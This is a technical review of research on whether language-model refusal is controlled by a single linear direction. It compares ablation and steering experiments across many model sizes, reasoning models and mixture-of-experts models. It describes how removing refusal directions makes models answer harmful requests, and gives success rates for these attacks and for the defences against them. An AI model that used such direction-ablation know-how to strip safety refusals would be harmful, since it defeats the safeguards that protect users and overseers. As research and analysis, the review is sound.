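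The group found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another, and ablating any of them stopped more refusals than ablating a random vector. But they were weaker than ordinary refusal directions, and each new one tended to be weaker than the last. Separately, the researchers added text to the prompt that they had optimised to suppress the first independent direction. The model then answered 36% of harmful requests, similar to the rate from ablating that direction. Difference-in-means directions gave rates of 53% to 80% across the models in the study. The independent directions are good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal, but not that each mechanism could replace the others.

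### Removing several directions together

When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated these independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the answer rate rose with each direction they added. With four or more, it was higher than with the difference-in-means direction alone, though further directions added little. By contrast, ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one.

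Researchers can stop refusals by removing either one direction or four others that are independent of it, and a simple sum can behave the same way. Suppose the model refuses when a total is 5 or above. The difference-in-means direction contributes 4 and the four independent directions contribute 1 each, for a total of 8. Removing the difference-in-means direction leaves 4, so the model stops refusing, and removing all four small ones has the same effect. Removing only three of the small ones leaves 5, so the model still refuses. The four small directions are jointly required in the sense that removing fewer of them isn't enough, but this doesn't rule out a single direction whose removal is enough.

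A single direction leaves some refusals in place. In another test on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers sampled several directions from its four-dimensional cone and kept whichever worked best on each prompt. With only a few samples, this gave a higher answer rate than sampling the same number of responses under one fixed direction. With many samples, random variation between responses mattered more. Different directions seem to work better for different prompts, so one direction can be enough for most harmful requests without being the best for all of them.

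Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, borrow two terms from safety engineering. A system is fail-open if one broken part lets everything through, and fail-closed if it still blocks when some parts break. They found that four ordinary chat models were fail-open. Ablating the difference-in-means direction alone sharply increased harmful answers, regardless of any other refusal directions the models had.

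They then trained models over ten rounds. In each round, they found a refusal direction, ablated it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse anyway. After this training, Llama 3 8B answered 0% of harmful prompts with no directions ablated and only 1% with all ten ablated. In a variant where each round ablated only the newest direction, the answer rate rose from 0% with none ablated to 97% with all ten ablated.

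The experiment shows that training can make refusal survive the removal of directions that earlier controlled it. The variant looks like a clear case of joint requirement, but the finished model may not need all ten directions removed. The researchers found them at different stages of training, and a new search might find one direction that has the same effect as several. The 1% result also doesn't mean that the other model has an eleventh direction. The last five directions barely appeared in its activations, and Coalson and Hong suspect that by then the model was refusing through something that no linear direction captures. The fail-open result in ordinary models depends on how developers currently train them, so it could change with the next generation.

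The single-direction claim may already have begun to fail. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that ablating one difference-in-means direction no longer works on recent models, though ablating several does. It also reports that attacks using optimised directions succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for difference-in-means. Some of the failures with one direction may therefore come from using a poor direction, which makes them weaker evidence against the claim that one is enough.

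### How many directions are needed?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measure the number of directions a researcher needs, where a cone measures the range of directions that work. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions, t, that reliably induces and suppresses a behaviour. Let S(k) be the share of responses that k directions successfully steer. Adding directions should help, or at least do no harm, until there are t of them, and make little difference after that:

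S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t

If the success rate were 40% with one direction, 65% with two, 85% with three and 86% with five, t would be 3. Both conditions must hold for addition and for ablation. A model can have a steering dimensionality of 1 and also a five-dimensional cone, because each direction in the cone is enough on its own.

Wang and colleagues tested 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For safety refusal, they took the difference in activation between the prompts in each of 200 harmful–harmless pairs, then extracted directions from these differences in three ways. K-means sorts the differences into groups and uses each group's average, so with one group it is the same as difference-in-means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the main directions of the differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts their average first,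 then finds the main ways they vary. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and showed the intended behaviour.

One direction was enough for safety refusal in both models. Adding it alone to harmless requests gave nearly the full effect, and ablating it stopped refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse them. All three extraction methods worked in Qwen, and K-means and SVD worked in Llama. PCA may have done worse in Llama because subtracting the average discards the quantity that difference-in-means relies on. These results support the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal and are further evidence against the claim that only one direction can.

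The evidence for saturation is less clear than the definition. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions began to make the responses incoherent, which lowered the success rate, so the test can't clearly show that ablating extra directions removes no more refusal. The two models also differ in both family and size, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

Wang and colleagues also studied refusal unrelated to harm, by telling the models to refuse every request and then asking harmless questions. Ablating the safety directions did little to stop these refusals. Joad and colleagues found different directions across categories of refusal. Both results count against the claim that all refusals share one direction.

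The researchers then tried to find directions for this instructed refusal. They had a language model write refusing and helpful responses to the same harmless questions, then compared the activations at the end of each response. Even five directions were not enough to control this refusal. In Llama, success at inducing refusal mostly levelled off after three K-means directions, and ablation was ineffective with any number of directions. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made the model's writing less coherent.

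Wang and colleagues conclude that instructed refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal, but their extraction method could also explain the result. They took the new directions from activations at the end of a response, when the refusal was already written, whereas the safety directions came from prompts the model had not yet answered. In Llama, the five new directions also failed to stop refusals of plainly harmful requests, which a single safety direction could stop. The method must have missed a direction that works for those requests, so it may have missed one for instructed refusal too. They also ablated only the layers between one-third and two-thirds of the model's depth, so the instruction to refuse could still affect later layers through earlier tokens. Instructed refusal may need more than five directions, but so far we know only that these five were not enough.

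## Do smaller models have messier refusal mechanisms?

A small model has a narrower residual stream than a large one and usually fewer layers, so it may have less capacity to form one clean, stable feature for refusal. It might instead rely on several weaker signals that vary by layer or by type of request. A single direction would then control only part of its refusal.

But smaller models' narrower width could also make refusal simpler. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that extra width lets larger Qwen 2.5 models hold more refusal directions. If so, small models should hold fewer. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* describes the refusal subspace of small models as reducible to one dimension. It cites Arditi and colleagues, who reported the same result for models of up to 72 billion parameters, so their study isn't evidence that small and large models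 differ.

### Seven models under 10 billion parameters

The main evidence for messier refusal in small models comes from an informal project that one researcher published as a forum post and a set of web pages. *Refusal Structure Across Models* compares seven chat models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researcher computed difference-in-means vectors at different layers of each model, ablated them one at a time throughout the model, and collected responses to 100 harmful prompts. DeepSeek, another language model, scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance with the request, and scored it again for coherence. These are the average compliance scores for the best single vector in each model:

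| Model | Peak answer rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 15% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | about 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 80% |

The Llama models fit the hypothesis, since one direction works well at 8 billion parameters and badly at 1 and 3 billion. The other families don't fit it, and three of their models with fewer than 3 billion parameters had higher rates than Llama 3.1 8B. Lack of room also can't explain why the peak rate was 15% for Llama 3.2 3B and 96% for Qwen3 1.7B, because both models have 28 layers and the Llama model has the wider residual stream, with 3,072 dimensions against 2,048.

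The scores are imprecise. An average of 21% on 100 prompts could mean 21 full answers or 42 half-answers. Half-answers may have been common in Llama 3.2 1B, because *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct* describes many responses that mixed guidance with warnings or partial refusals. With only 100 prompts, chance could also move a rate of 21% by about eight points either way, so the order of the two small Llama models is unreliable. When the researcher retested them on 500 prompts, the best single vector gave about 25% in the 1B model and 26% in the 3B model. The gap between these rates and the 80% to 96% in other models is far too large to be due to chance.

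### What the similarity maps show

To see whether the refusal direction changes across a model's layers, the researcher calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors from every pair of layers and plotted the results as a coloured grid. The diagonal is always 1 because it shows each layer's similarity to itself. A direction that stays the same through many layers appears as a bright block, while one that keeps changing leaves only the cells near the diagonal bright.

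*Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* shows that the vectors from the middle and later layers of Qwen 1.8B are similar to one another. The best vectors came from layers 14 to 16, within that range. In Llama 3.2 1B, only neighbouring layers had similar vectors, as we would expect from layer-diffuse refusal.

Some of this contrast could come from the number of layers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar vectors in any model. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so each layer in the smaller model covers twice as large a share of its depth. If the direction turned by the same total amount in both models, it would turn twice as far per layer in the smaller one.

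A bright block also doesn't show which vector controls refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors from about layer 15 onwards were nearly identical, but the best one came from layer 9. Ablating it gave a rate of 80%, compared with 34% for the layer 10 vector and 10% for the layer 8 vector. The researcher suggests that processing near layer 9 determines whether this model refuses and that later layers carry the result forward. That would explain why the later vectors are so similar but control refusal poorly. So the missing block in Llama 3.2 1B doesn't by itself rule out a single direction that controls its refusal.

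Refusal information was easy to find in the small model. The researcher measured how well each vector separated harmful from harmless prompts using Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. At layer 13 of Llama 3.2 1B, d was 6.8, so the two groups barely overlapped, yet ablating that vector gave an answer rate of only about 11%. The layer 9 vector separated the groups slightly less well, with a d of 6.1, but ablating it gave the peak answer rate of 21%. A vector can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts very well and still have little effect on how the model responds to them.

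### Why one direction per layer can look like several

The researcher next removed several directions at once from Llama 3.2 1B. Ablating the space spanned by the vectors from layers 7 to 10 raised the answer rate from 21% to about 36%. The researcher concluded that refusal in this model occupies a low-rank subspace, meaning one with a few dimensions. But we would expect the same result if each layer used a single direction that changed from layer to layer.

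Suppose the average gap between harmful and harmless activations is (10, 0) at one layer and (5, 8.7) at a later one. Both gaps have length 10, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Ablating the first direction everywhere removes the whole gap at the first layer but leaves (0, 8.7) at the later one, which is 87% of its original length. In general, if the angle between the two directions is θ, the fraction of the later gap that remains is sin θ, so 30 degrees would leave half the gap and 10 degrees would leave 17%.

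A model like this could easily keep refusing after one direction is ablated. Ablating both directions everywhere removes the gap at both layers, so the refusals stop. Refusal then seems to need two directions, although neither layer uses more than one.

Now suppose refusal has two dimensions within one layer. Relative to the harmless average, requests about weapons might lie at (10, 0) and requests about fraud at (5, 8.7). Ablating the weapons direction leaves 87% of the fraud signal, and ablating both directions removes all of it. These figures are the same as before, so the four-layer test can't distinguish the two cases.

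To separate these explanations, the researcher would need to ablate each layer using only that layer's own difference-in-means vector. If the direction changes only between layers, this removes the whole gap in every layer. If weapons and fraud have different directions in the same layer, that layer's vector points halfway between them. Ablating it leaves half of each signal, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. The project did not include this test, so its results are compatible with layer-diffuse refusal, several directions in each layer, or both.

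The four-layer test also left most of the refusal in place. On the 500 prompts, removing three vectors together gave a rate of 37% in Llama 3.2 1B, but removing two more lowered it to 30%. Removing a larger space that contains the smaller one should remove at least as much of the refusal signal, so the drop must come from noise or damage to the model's answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rate rose from 26% with one vector to 34% with three and 37% with five. So even if refusal in these models occupies a low-rank subspace, the pooled vectors miss much of it.

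After reading the responses, the researcher proposed that Llama 3.2 1B has two tiers of refusal. After ablation, the model sometimes answered requests about theft or evading the police but usually still refused requests about murder or explosives. The second tier would be a deeper safeguard that linear methods can't reach. To look for it, the researcher computed new vectors from more extreme prompts. The peak rate rose from 21% to 26.5%, which could be chance.

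A single mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model refuses whenever a signal is above 4, and the signal is 6 for theft and 12 for murder. If ablation removes half of the signal, it falls to 3 for theft and 6 for murder, so the model answers the theft request and still refuses the murder request. The second tier would then be what remains of the same signal after an incomplete ablation.

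### Was the vector at fault?

A single direction may also have failed in the small Llama models because the researcher didn't find the best one. The project took candidate directions only from the last token of each prompt, which gives 16 candidates in a 16-layer model. Siu and colleagues searched five token positions, which would give 80 candidates in the same model.

The choice of harmless prompts may matter too. The researcher matched every harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. For instance, a question about smuggling items through airport security was paired with one about how airport security detects them. This should cancel out the subject and leave only the difference in intent.

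Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, compared harmful prompts in Qwen 3.5 2B with harmless prompts on either the same topics or unrelated ones. Using unrelated topics, Petrov found directions at six layers that stopped all ten test refusals. With matched topics, the model still refused at least nine of the ten at every layer and strength. Petrov argues that matching makes the difference between the average activations about ten times shorter, and therefore too weak to use.

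The length of the difference vector alone shouldn't matter in ordinary ablation, because the formula uses only the vector's direction. But the same amount of noise turns a short vector more than a long one. An error of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees. With too few prompts, a matched comparison could therefore give a direction that is mostly noise.

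Petrov's experiment is weak evidence about the Llama models. It had ten test prompts and removed seven or more directions at a time, and most layers in Qwen 3.5 2B use a different kind of attention from the project's models. Matched prompts also worked well elsewhere in the project, in Qwen 1.8B, where the layer 14 vector gave a rate of 89.4% with matched prompts and 89.6% with randomised pairs. Changing only the pairing doesn't change the vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this comparison is informative only if the randomised version also used different harmless prompts. At most, matching may have hurt the small Llama models more than it hurt Qwen.

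The evidence for a faulty vector is stronger in Llama 3.2 3B itself. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) intervened only at the last layer of eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating the usual difference-in-means direction gave an answer rate of 10%. Ablating a single direction gave 57% once they had corrected it for what it shared with activations on harmless prompts. The affine correction of Marshall and colleagues addresses a related problem.

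Both rates come from the same layer of the same model, with one direction removed each time. A rate of 10% or 20% in this model is therefore poor evidence that its refusal needs several directions. The correction may not help as much when researchers ablate a direction throughout the model, as they did in the other studies. The correction also raised the rate in Llama 3.1 8B, from 34% to 63%, so the problem was not limited to small models.

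### Other models under 4 billion parameters

A single direction worked well in at least one small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, although single directions should work badly in most small models if small size makes refusal messy. Leung (2026) tested the model with the standard method in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*. Ablating one direction lowered its refusal rate on new harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, while ablating a random direction left it at 100%. Adding the fitted direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 16% to 84%, but adding a random vector of the same length didn't raise them at all. A second run with different prompts gave similar results. Leung chose the effect size that would count as a success before running the test.

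Leung counted a response as a refusal only if it opened with a stock phrase. This may be why the result looks much cleaner than the 53% answer rate that Wollschläger and colleagues reported for the same model. They used different prompts and a judge that marks down empty answers.

Leung couldn't test Gemma 3 1B because it refused only about 40% of the harmful prompts to begin with, below the 50% minimum Leung had set for measuring a fall in refusals. Very small models are probably more likely to refuse too few prompts to be tested, and we shouldn't count this as evidence that refusal has no single direction.

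Other small models also have usable single directions. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) covers Ministral models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL vision-language models with 2, 4 and 8 billion. The researchers removed the parts of each refusal vector that overlapped with other abilities and writing style. Ablating the cleaned vector cut refusals to between 0% and 2% in all five models, so refusals were no harder to remove from the smallest model in each family than from the largest.

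In Qwen3-VL 4B, the ordinary vector also reduced refusals to 0%, but it changed the model's other outputs far more than the cleaned vector did, with a KL divergence of 2.09 compared with 0.04. One direction could still control refusal cleanly in that model, so the apparent messiness came from how the vector was estimated. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports an answer rate of 88% for a single direction in Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of similar size.

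There is less evidence for models below 1 billion parameters. The smallest model that Dang and Ngo tested was Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They calculated that one corrected direction would change the first token of the response on at least 70% of harmful prompts in each of their eight models, including this one. That suggests a single direction has a strong influence even at this size. However, a different first token doesn't always lead to a different answer.

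*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question because it doesn't know the answer. In Qwen3 1.7B, three directions found by different methods lay 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet adding any of them made the model open most of its wrong answers with a refusal phrase. Only about a third of these openings became complete refusals, and the model usually went back to answering the question. The share was also about a third when Kazei forced the model to start with the refusal phrase without changing its activations. The directions seem to control little beyond the opening words, so a small model can have several widely separated directions with the same limited effect.

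### Messy refusal in larger models

One direction also fails in models well above 4 billion parameters. *SOM Directions are Better than One* reports that a single difference-in-means direction gives answer rates of 39% in Gemma 2 9B, 15% in Llama 3 8B and 0% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 88% in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 3B.

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction easily passed their tests in Llama 3 8B, so the 15% probably reflects the method as much as the model. The informal project got 80% in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, while Dang and Ngo got 34% from the last layer alone. These differences between studies of nearly the same model are about as large as the gap between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B in the project. Comparisons between sizes are therefore of little use unless they use the same method throughout. The project did so, but it included only three sizes of Llama.

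Dang and Ngo also found a second stage of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. After they ablated the corrected direction, the model no longer opened with a refusal, but it later steered away from the request in 116 of 240 responses. They found another direction that separated these responses from real answers, but ablating it alone did not raise the answer rate. Switching between the two directions as the model wrote worked no better than using only the first. This second stage resembles the second tier proposed for Llama 3.2 1B, but Gemma 2 9B is several times larger.

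Refusal was even harder to remove in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the direction from the end of the prompt overturned only 4% of refusals on new requests, and one from the last token of the model's reasoning overturned none. A direction averaged over the whole reasoning text removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. The researchers conclude that refusal in this model does not pass through a single-direction bottleneck. They tested only three ways of estimating the direction, so another method might find one that works.

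*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes refusal as nonlinear and multidimensional in six models from three families, and reports that its form varies with architecture and layer. The evidence comes from methods that compress activations into a few dimensions for inspection. These methods can show that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form complicated shapes, but not that refusal depends on those shapes.

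Small size alone therefore doesn't make refusal messy, and some larger models have messy refusal too. The two small Llama 3.2 models may still be unusual. But Meta made them by pruning and distilling larger Llama models, so any real difference from Llama 3.1 8B could come from that process rather than from their size.

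## Do larger models need more directions?

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. With the difference-in-means direction removed, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 80% of harmful requests, but the 14-billion-parameter model answered only 6%. Winninger concludes that one direction is not enough at 8 billion parameters or more. In the small Llama models, by contrast, one direction worked far better at 8 billion parameters than at 1 or 3 billion.

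Winninger argued for the same conclusion in an earlier forum post, using a method that groups harmful prompts by topic and computes a difference-in-means vector for each group. This method takes seconds on the laptop Winninger used, while the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues, which can also find several directions, takes hours.

### Ranking directions with a classifier

The method trains a classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations at the last token. A linear classifier would depend on a single direction, so Winninger uses a nonlinear one, which can depend on different directions for different prompts. For each prompt, the method computes the classifier's gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the activation would change the classifier's output most. It then combines the gradients from all the prompts into one matrix:

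M = average of g gᵀ

The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue, μ, which measures how strongly the classifier's output depends on that direction. The method ranks the directions by eigenvalue, largest first, then retrains the classifier with more weight on the high-ranking ones. It usually runs this cycle six times in all.

Suppose activations have two entries and the gradient is (2, 0) for half of the prompts and (0, 1) for the other half. The eigenvalues are then 2 for the first axis and 0.5 for the second, so the first axis ranks higher.

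To limit damage to the model, Winninger removes the first direction completely but only a fraction of each later one. That fraction is the direction's eigenvalue divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the example, this would remove all of the component along the first axis and a quarter of the component along the second. "Removing five directions" in this study therefore means removing the first and weakening the other four.

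The ranking shows what the classifier depends on, which may not be what the model's refusals depend on. Winninger also chose layers by how accurately the classifier sorted new prompts, not by how much ablation at those layers changed the model's behaviour. A layer where the classifier is accurate can be a poor place to control behaviour, and using even a layer next to the best one can make a single direction look inadequate, as in Llama 3.1 8B.

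### Results for four sizes of Qwen3

Winninger fitted the directions to pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. Two language models then judged the altered models' answers to harmful requests, and an answer counted only if it contained harmful information. The judges agreed on 84% of responses, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Model | Unaltered | Difference-in-means direction removed | One new direction | Three new directions | Five new directions |
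|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Extra directions helped most at 8 billion parameters, where they raised the answer rate from 20% to 73%. At 14 billion, even five directions left most refusals in place.

The number of directions a model seems to need also depends on the method. With five directions in Qwen3 8B, the answer rate was 73% for the new method, 37% for the topic groups and 34% for Winninger's version of the gradient search. In Qwen3 4B, the rates for the same three methods were 92%, 91% and 56%. Winninger writes that Qwen3 8B needs at least three directions to pass 50%, but that is true only of directions from the new method, because five directions from either of the other two were not enough.

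### Random directions in the smallest model

As a control, Winninger removed random directions instead of fitted ones. This did not reduce refusals in the three larger models, and removing up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in the 8B and 14B models. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, the answer rate rose from 22% to 45%.

The residual stream of Qwen3 1.7B has 2,048 dimensions, so on average a random direction accounts for 1/2,048 of an activation's squared length, and five random directions account for about 0.24%. If removing so little can double the answer rate, refusal in this model must be easy to disturb, so a high answer rate after ablation is weaker evidence that the model has a clean refusal direction.

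The control also makes the difference between the two smallest models less certain. In Qwen3 1.7B, difference-in-means raised the answer rate by 58 percentage points, from 22% to 80%, but 80% is only 35 points above the highest rate with random directions. In Qwen3 4B, difference-in-means added 49 points, and random directions added nothing. One direction may therefore have had as much specific effect at 4 billion parameters as at 1.7 billion. But random disturbance can't explain the sharp fall between 4 and 8 billion.

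Not all small models are this fragile, since ablating a random direction had no effect in Leung's test of Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

### Extra directions that do not induce refusal

If Qwen3 8B has several refusal directions, adding each one should make it refuse harmless requests. Winninger tested this with the top five. The first direction induced refusal. The second did so for some requests, but the model soon wrote nonsense as the strength increased. The third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth had none. Winninger can't say whether the cause is a mistake in the code or a misunderstanding of how the refusal subspace is arranged.

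These results don't fit a model with several separate triggers for refusal, because adding any one trigger should then be enough to cause a refusal. They also don't fit a model that needs all five signals at once, because removing any one should then stop refusals, and removing the first direction alone gave an answer rate of only 20%. Leaving the first direction out of the set also made the other four much less effective.

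A single direction that the method estimated badly would fit better. Suppose refusal in a model really depends on one direction r, and the method's first two directions, v₁ and v₂, each capture part of it:

r = 0.8 v₁ + 0.6 v₂

Removing v₁ leaves a refusal signal 60% as long as before, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. Removing v₂ alone leaves 80%. Removing both eliminates the signal, so refusal appears to need two directions, although removing r alone would have done the same. If a later direction captured only a tenth of r, adding it would induce refusal very inefficiently, and the model might produce nonsense before it refused.

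The extra directions in Qwen3 8B meet only half of Wang and colleagues' definition of steering dimensionality, which requires control by both addition and ablation. This doesn't prove that the model has only one refusal direction. To test whether it does, researchers would need to look for a better single direction in the same model.

### Better single directions at 8 and 14 billion parameters

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found such a direction in Qwen3 8B. They ran the model on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then subtracted its average activation on the prompts it consistently answered from its average activation on those it consistently refused. They tried the resulting vectors from different layers and kept the one whose ablation increased harmful answers most while the output stayed coherent.

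On 487 new prompts, ablating a single direction reduced the refusal rate of Qwen3 8B from 60.0% to 8.5%. A second direction, averaged over the reasoning text instead of the tokens at the end of the prompt, reduced it to 7.5%. Yamaguchi and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it complies, and count a prompt as refused when its average score over repeated attempts is below 0.4. Under that rule, a prompt the model still refuses half the time can count as answered.

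They also tested 24 prompts that all four of their models had always refused. The average score for Qwen3 8B on these prompts rose to about 0.6 with the end-of-prompt direction and 0.5 with the reasoning direction. One direction therefore left many of the refusals in place, but its effect was much larger than one would expect from the 7% in Winninger's test.

The result for the 14B model differs even more from Winninger's. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a 91% answer rate in Qwen3 14B after the researchers ablated one direction, chosen for its effect on refusal. Ablating Winninger's difference-in-means direction in the same model gave a rate of 6%.

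These studies used different harmful requests and judges, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but differences in scoring are unlikely to explain a gap between 6% and 91%. More likely, Winninger's method missed a good direction in the larger models, perhaps because it chose layers by classification accuracy. Other models of this size, such as Llama 3.1 8B and the related Qwen3-VL 8B, also have usable single directions.

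Winninger's gradient search chooses a direction by its effect on the model, yet its best single direction gave only 23% in Qwen3 8B, which counts against this explanation. However, Winninger switched the model's reasoning off during that search, because the training loss only works if the answer begins immediately with words such as "Sure" or "I". With reasoning on, Qwen3 usually begins with "Okay", whether or not it goes on to refuse. A direction tuned to change the opening of a direct answer may have much less effect on an answer that follows long reasoning.

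Difference-in-means can also be improved without adding directions. *Refusal Steering* (2025), which studies refusals on sensitive topics, adjusts the vector for how activations vary among non-refusals and reports that the adjusted vectors generalise better across prompts.

Winninger used the same method at every size, so the fall from 51% to 7% still needs an explanation. Good directions may be harder to find in the larger Qwen3 models, because fewer layers have one or because the classifier's top directions differ more from those that control refusal. Either would be a real effect of size, or of another difference between these models, but wouldn't mean that refusal needs more directions.

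### Why did five directions fail at 14 billion parameters?

The 91% answer rate from a single direction makes it unlikely, at least for ordinary harmful requests, that refusal in Qwen3 14B has many more than five dimensions or that its mechanism is nonlinear and no set of directions captures it. If refusal had many more than five dimensions, we would also expect each extra direction to remove a little more of it, but going from three directions to five raised the answer rate only from 17% to 19%.

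The method might also have failed for reasons specific to this model. Winninger only weakened the directions after the first. If their eigenvalues fall off faster in the 14B model than in the 8B model, the edit would have left more of those directions in place, but the paper doesn't give the eigenvalues. This can't be the whole explanation, because the topic-group directions aren't scaled by eigenvalues, and five of them still reached only 12%.

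There are also signs of a technical problem. Ablation hardly changed the 8B model's score on the exam questions in MMLU, but it lowered the 14B model's score, which Winninger can't explain. An edit that damages general ability but leaves refusal intact has probably removed something other than what controls refusal. In the earlier forum post, Winninger suspected rounding errors after a similar drop, because the edits to the 14B model used 16-bit numbers and those to the smaller models used 32-bit.

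### When the reasoning text carries the refusal

Reasoning models complicate the single-direction claim because a model can decide to refuse while it is writing its reasoning, then read that text when it writes the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its much larger R1 model. They subtracted a difference-in-means vector from the activations at one layer and measured answers to 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused:

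| Reasoning text | Steering while the model writes its answer | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

When the original reasoning is kept, the model's argument for refusing stays in its context as it writes the answer. Llama-2's default system prompt had a similar effect, preserving many refusals after ablation. Without the original reasoning, the same vector worked on 70% of requests. The rate rose to 94% when the model could write new reasoning under steering, and about half of that effect remained when Yang and colleagues kept the new reasoning but turned steering off.

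Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and reasoning text together maintain refusal, and that a single direction does not fully capture it. Their evidence for two influences is good but comes from one model. The 94% result is the better test of whether one direction is enough to stop refusals, because a steered model would normally write its reasoning under steering too. The 39% result comes from an artificial setup where steering begins after the model has already argued for refusal. A low answer rate in a reasoning model may therefore mean that steering began too late, not that the model has more refusal directions.

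Yamaguchi and colleagues confirmed the influence of the reasoning text without changing activations. They had four models write five pieces of reasoning for each prompt, then five answers for each piece. For a given prompt, answers that followed the same reasoning varied much less than answers that followed different reasoning. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome on prompts where the reasoning mattered most. For one harmful request, the model refused in all 15 attempts when the reasoning opened by describing someone else asking the question, but nearly always complied when it opened with the model trying to work out the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

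They then ablated one direction at a time in all four models:

| Model | Refusal rate before ablation | Direction from the end of the prompt | Direction from the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The reasoning direction and the end-of-prompt direction generally had low cosine similarity, so these models have at least two widely separated directions that each stop most refusals. On the 24 hardest prompts, the reasoning direction did much better in the distilled Llama model, with an average score of 0.89 compared with 0.29 for the end-of-prompt direction. The end-of-prompt direction did somewhat better in the other three models.

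Removing the reasoning direction, however, usually lowered the models' scores on hard mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Ablating one direction is enough to stop most refusals in these models, but it doesn't meet the requirement that other behaviour stay intact. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate cleanly from general ability in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. They may be right, but they didn't try to reduce the side effects by cleaning the vector, which *Surgical Refusal Ablation* did.

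### Many experts, one direction

Many of the largest current models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the single MLP in each layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. Refusal could depend on different experts for different requests, which would make a single direction less likely to work.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that subtracting one direction still reduced refusal in three mixture-of-experts models. They subtracted a difference-in-means vector from the residual stream at one layer and tested 100 harmful requests. The answer rate rose from 10% to 94% in GPT-OSS-20B, from 46% to 92% in Mixtral 8x7B, and from 64% to 90% in OLMoE, though OLMoE refused too few requests before steering to be a strong test. When the system prompt instructed the models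 to refuse harmful requests, the answer rate with steering was lower in GPT-OSS-20B and Mixtral, between 66% and 83%.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B contradicts *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, which found no single direction that stopped most refusals while leaving the output coherent. Marbut and colleagues counted incoherent responses separately, so incoherence can't explain their 94%. Yamaguchi and colleagues also stopped most refusals in this model with one direction, though their end-of-prompt direction left 40% of outputs on the hardest prompts unfinished. GPT-OSS-20B therefore seems to have usable single directions, but some of the obvious candidates work badly or damage the model.

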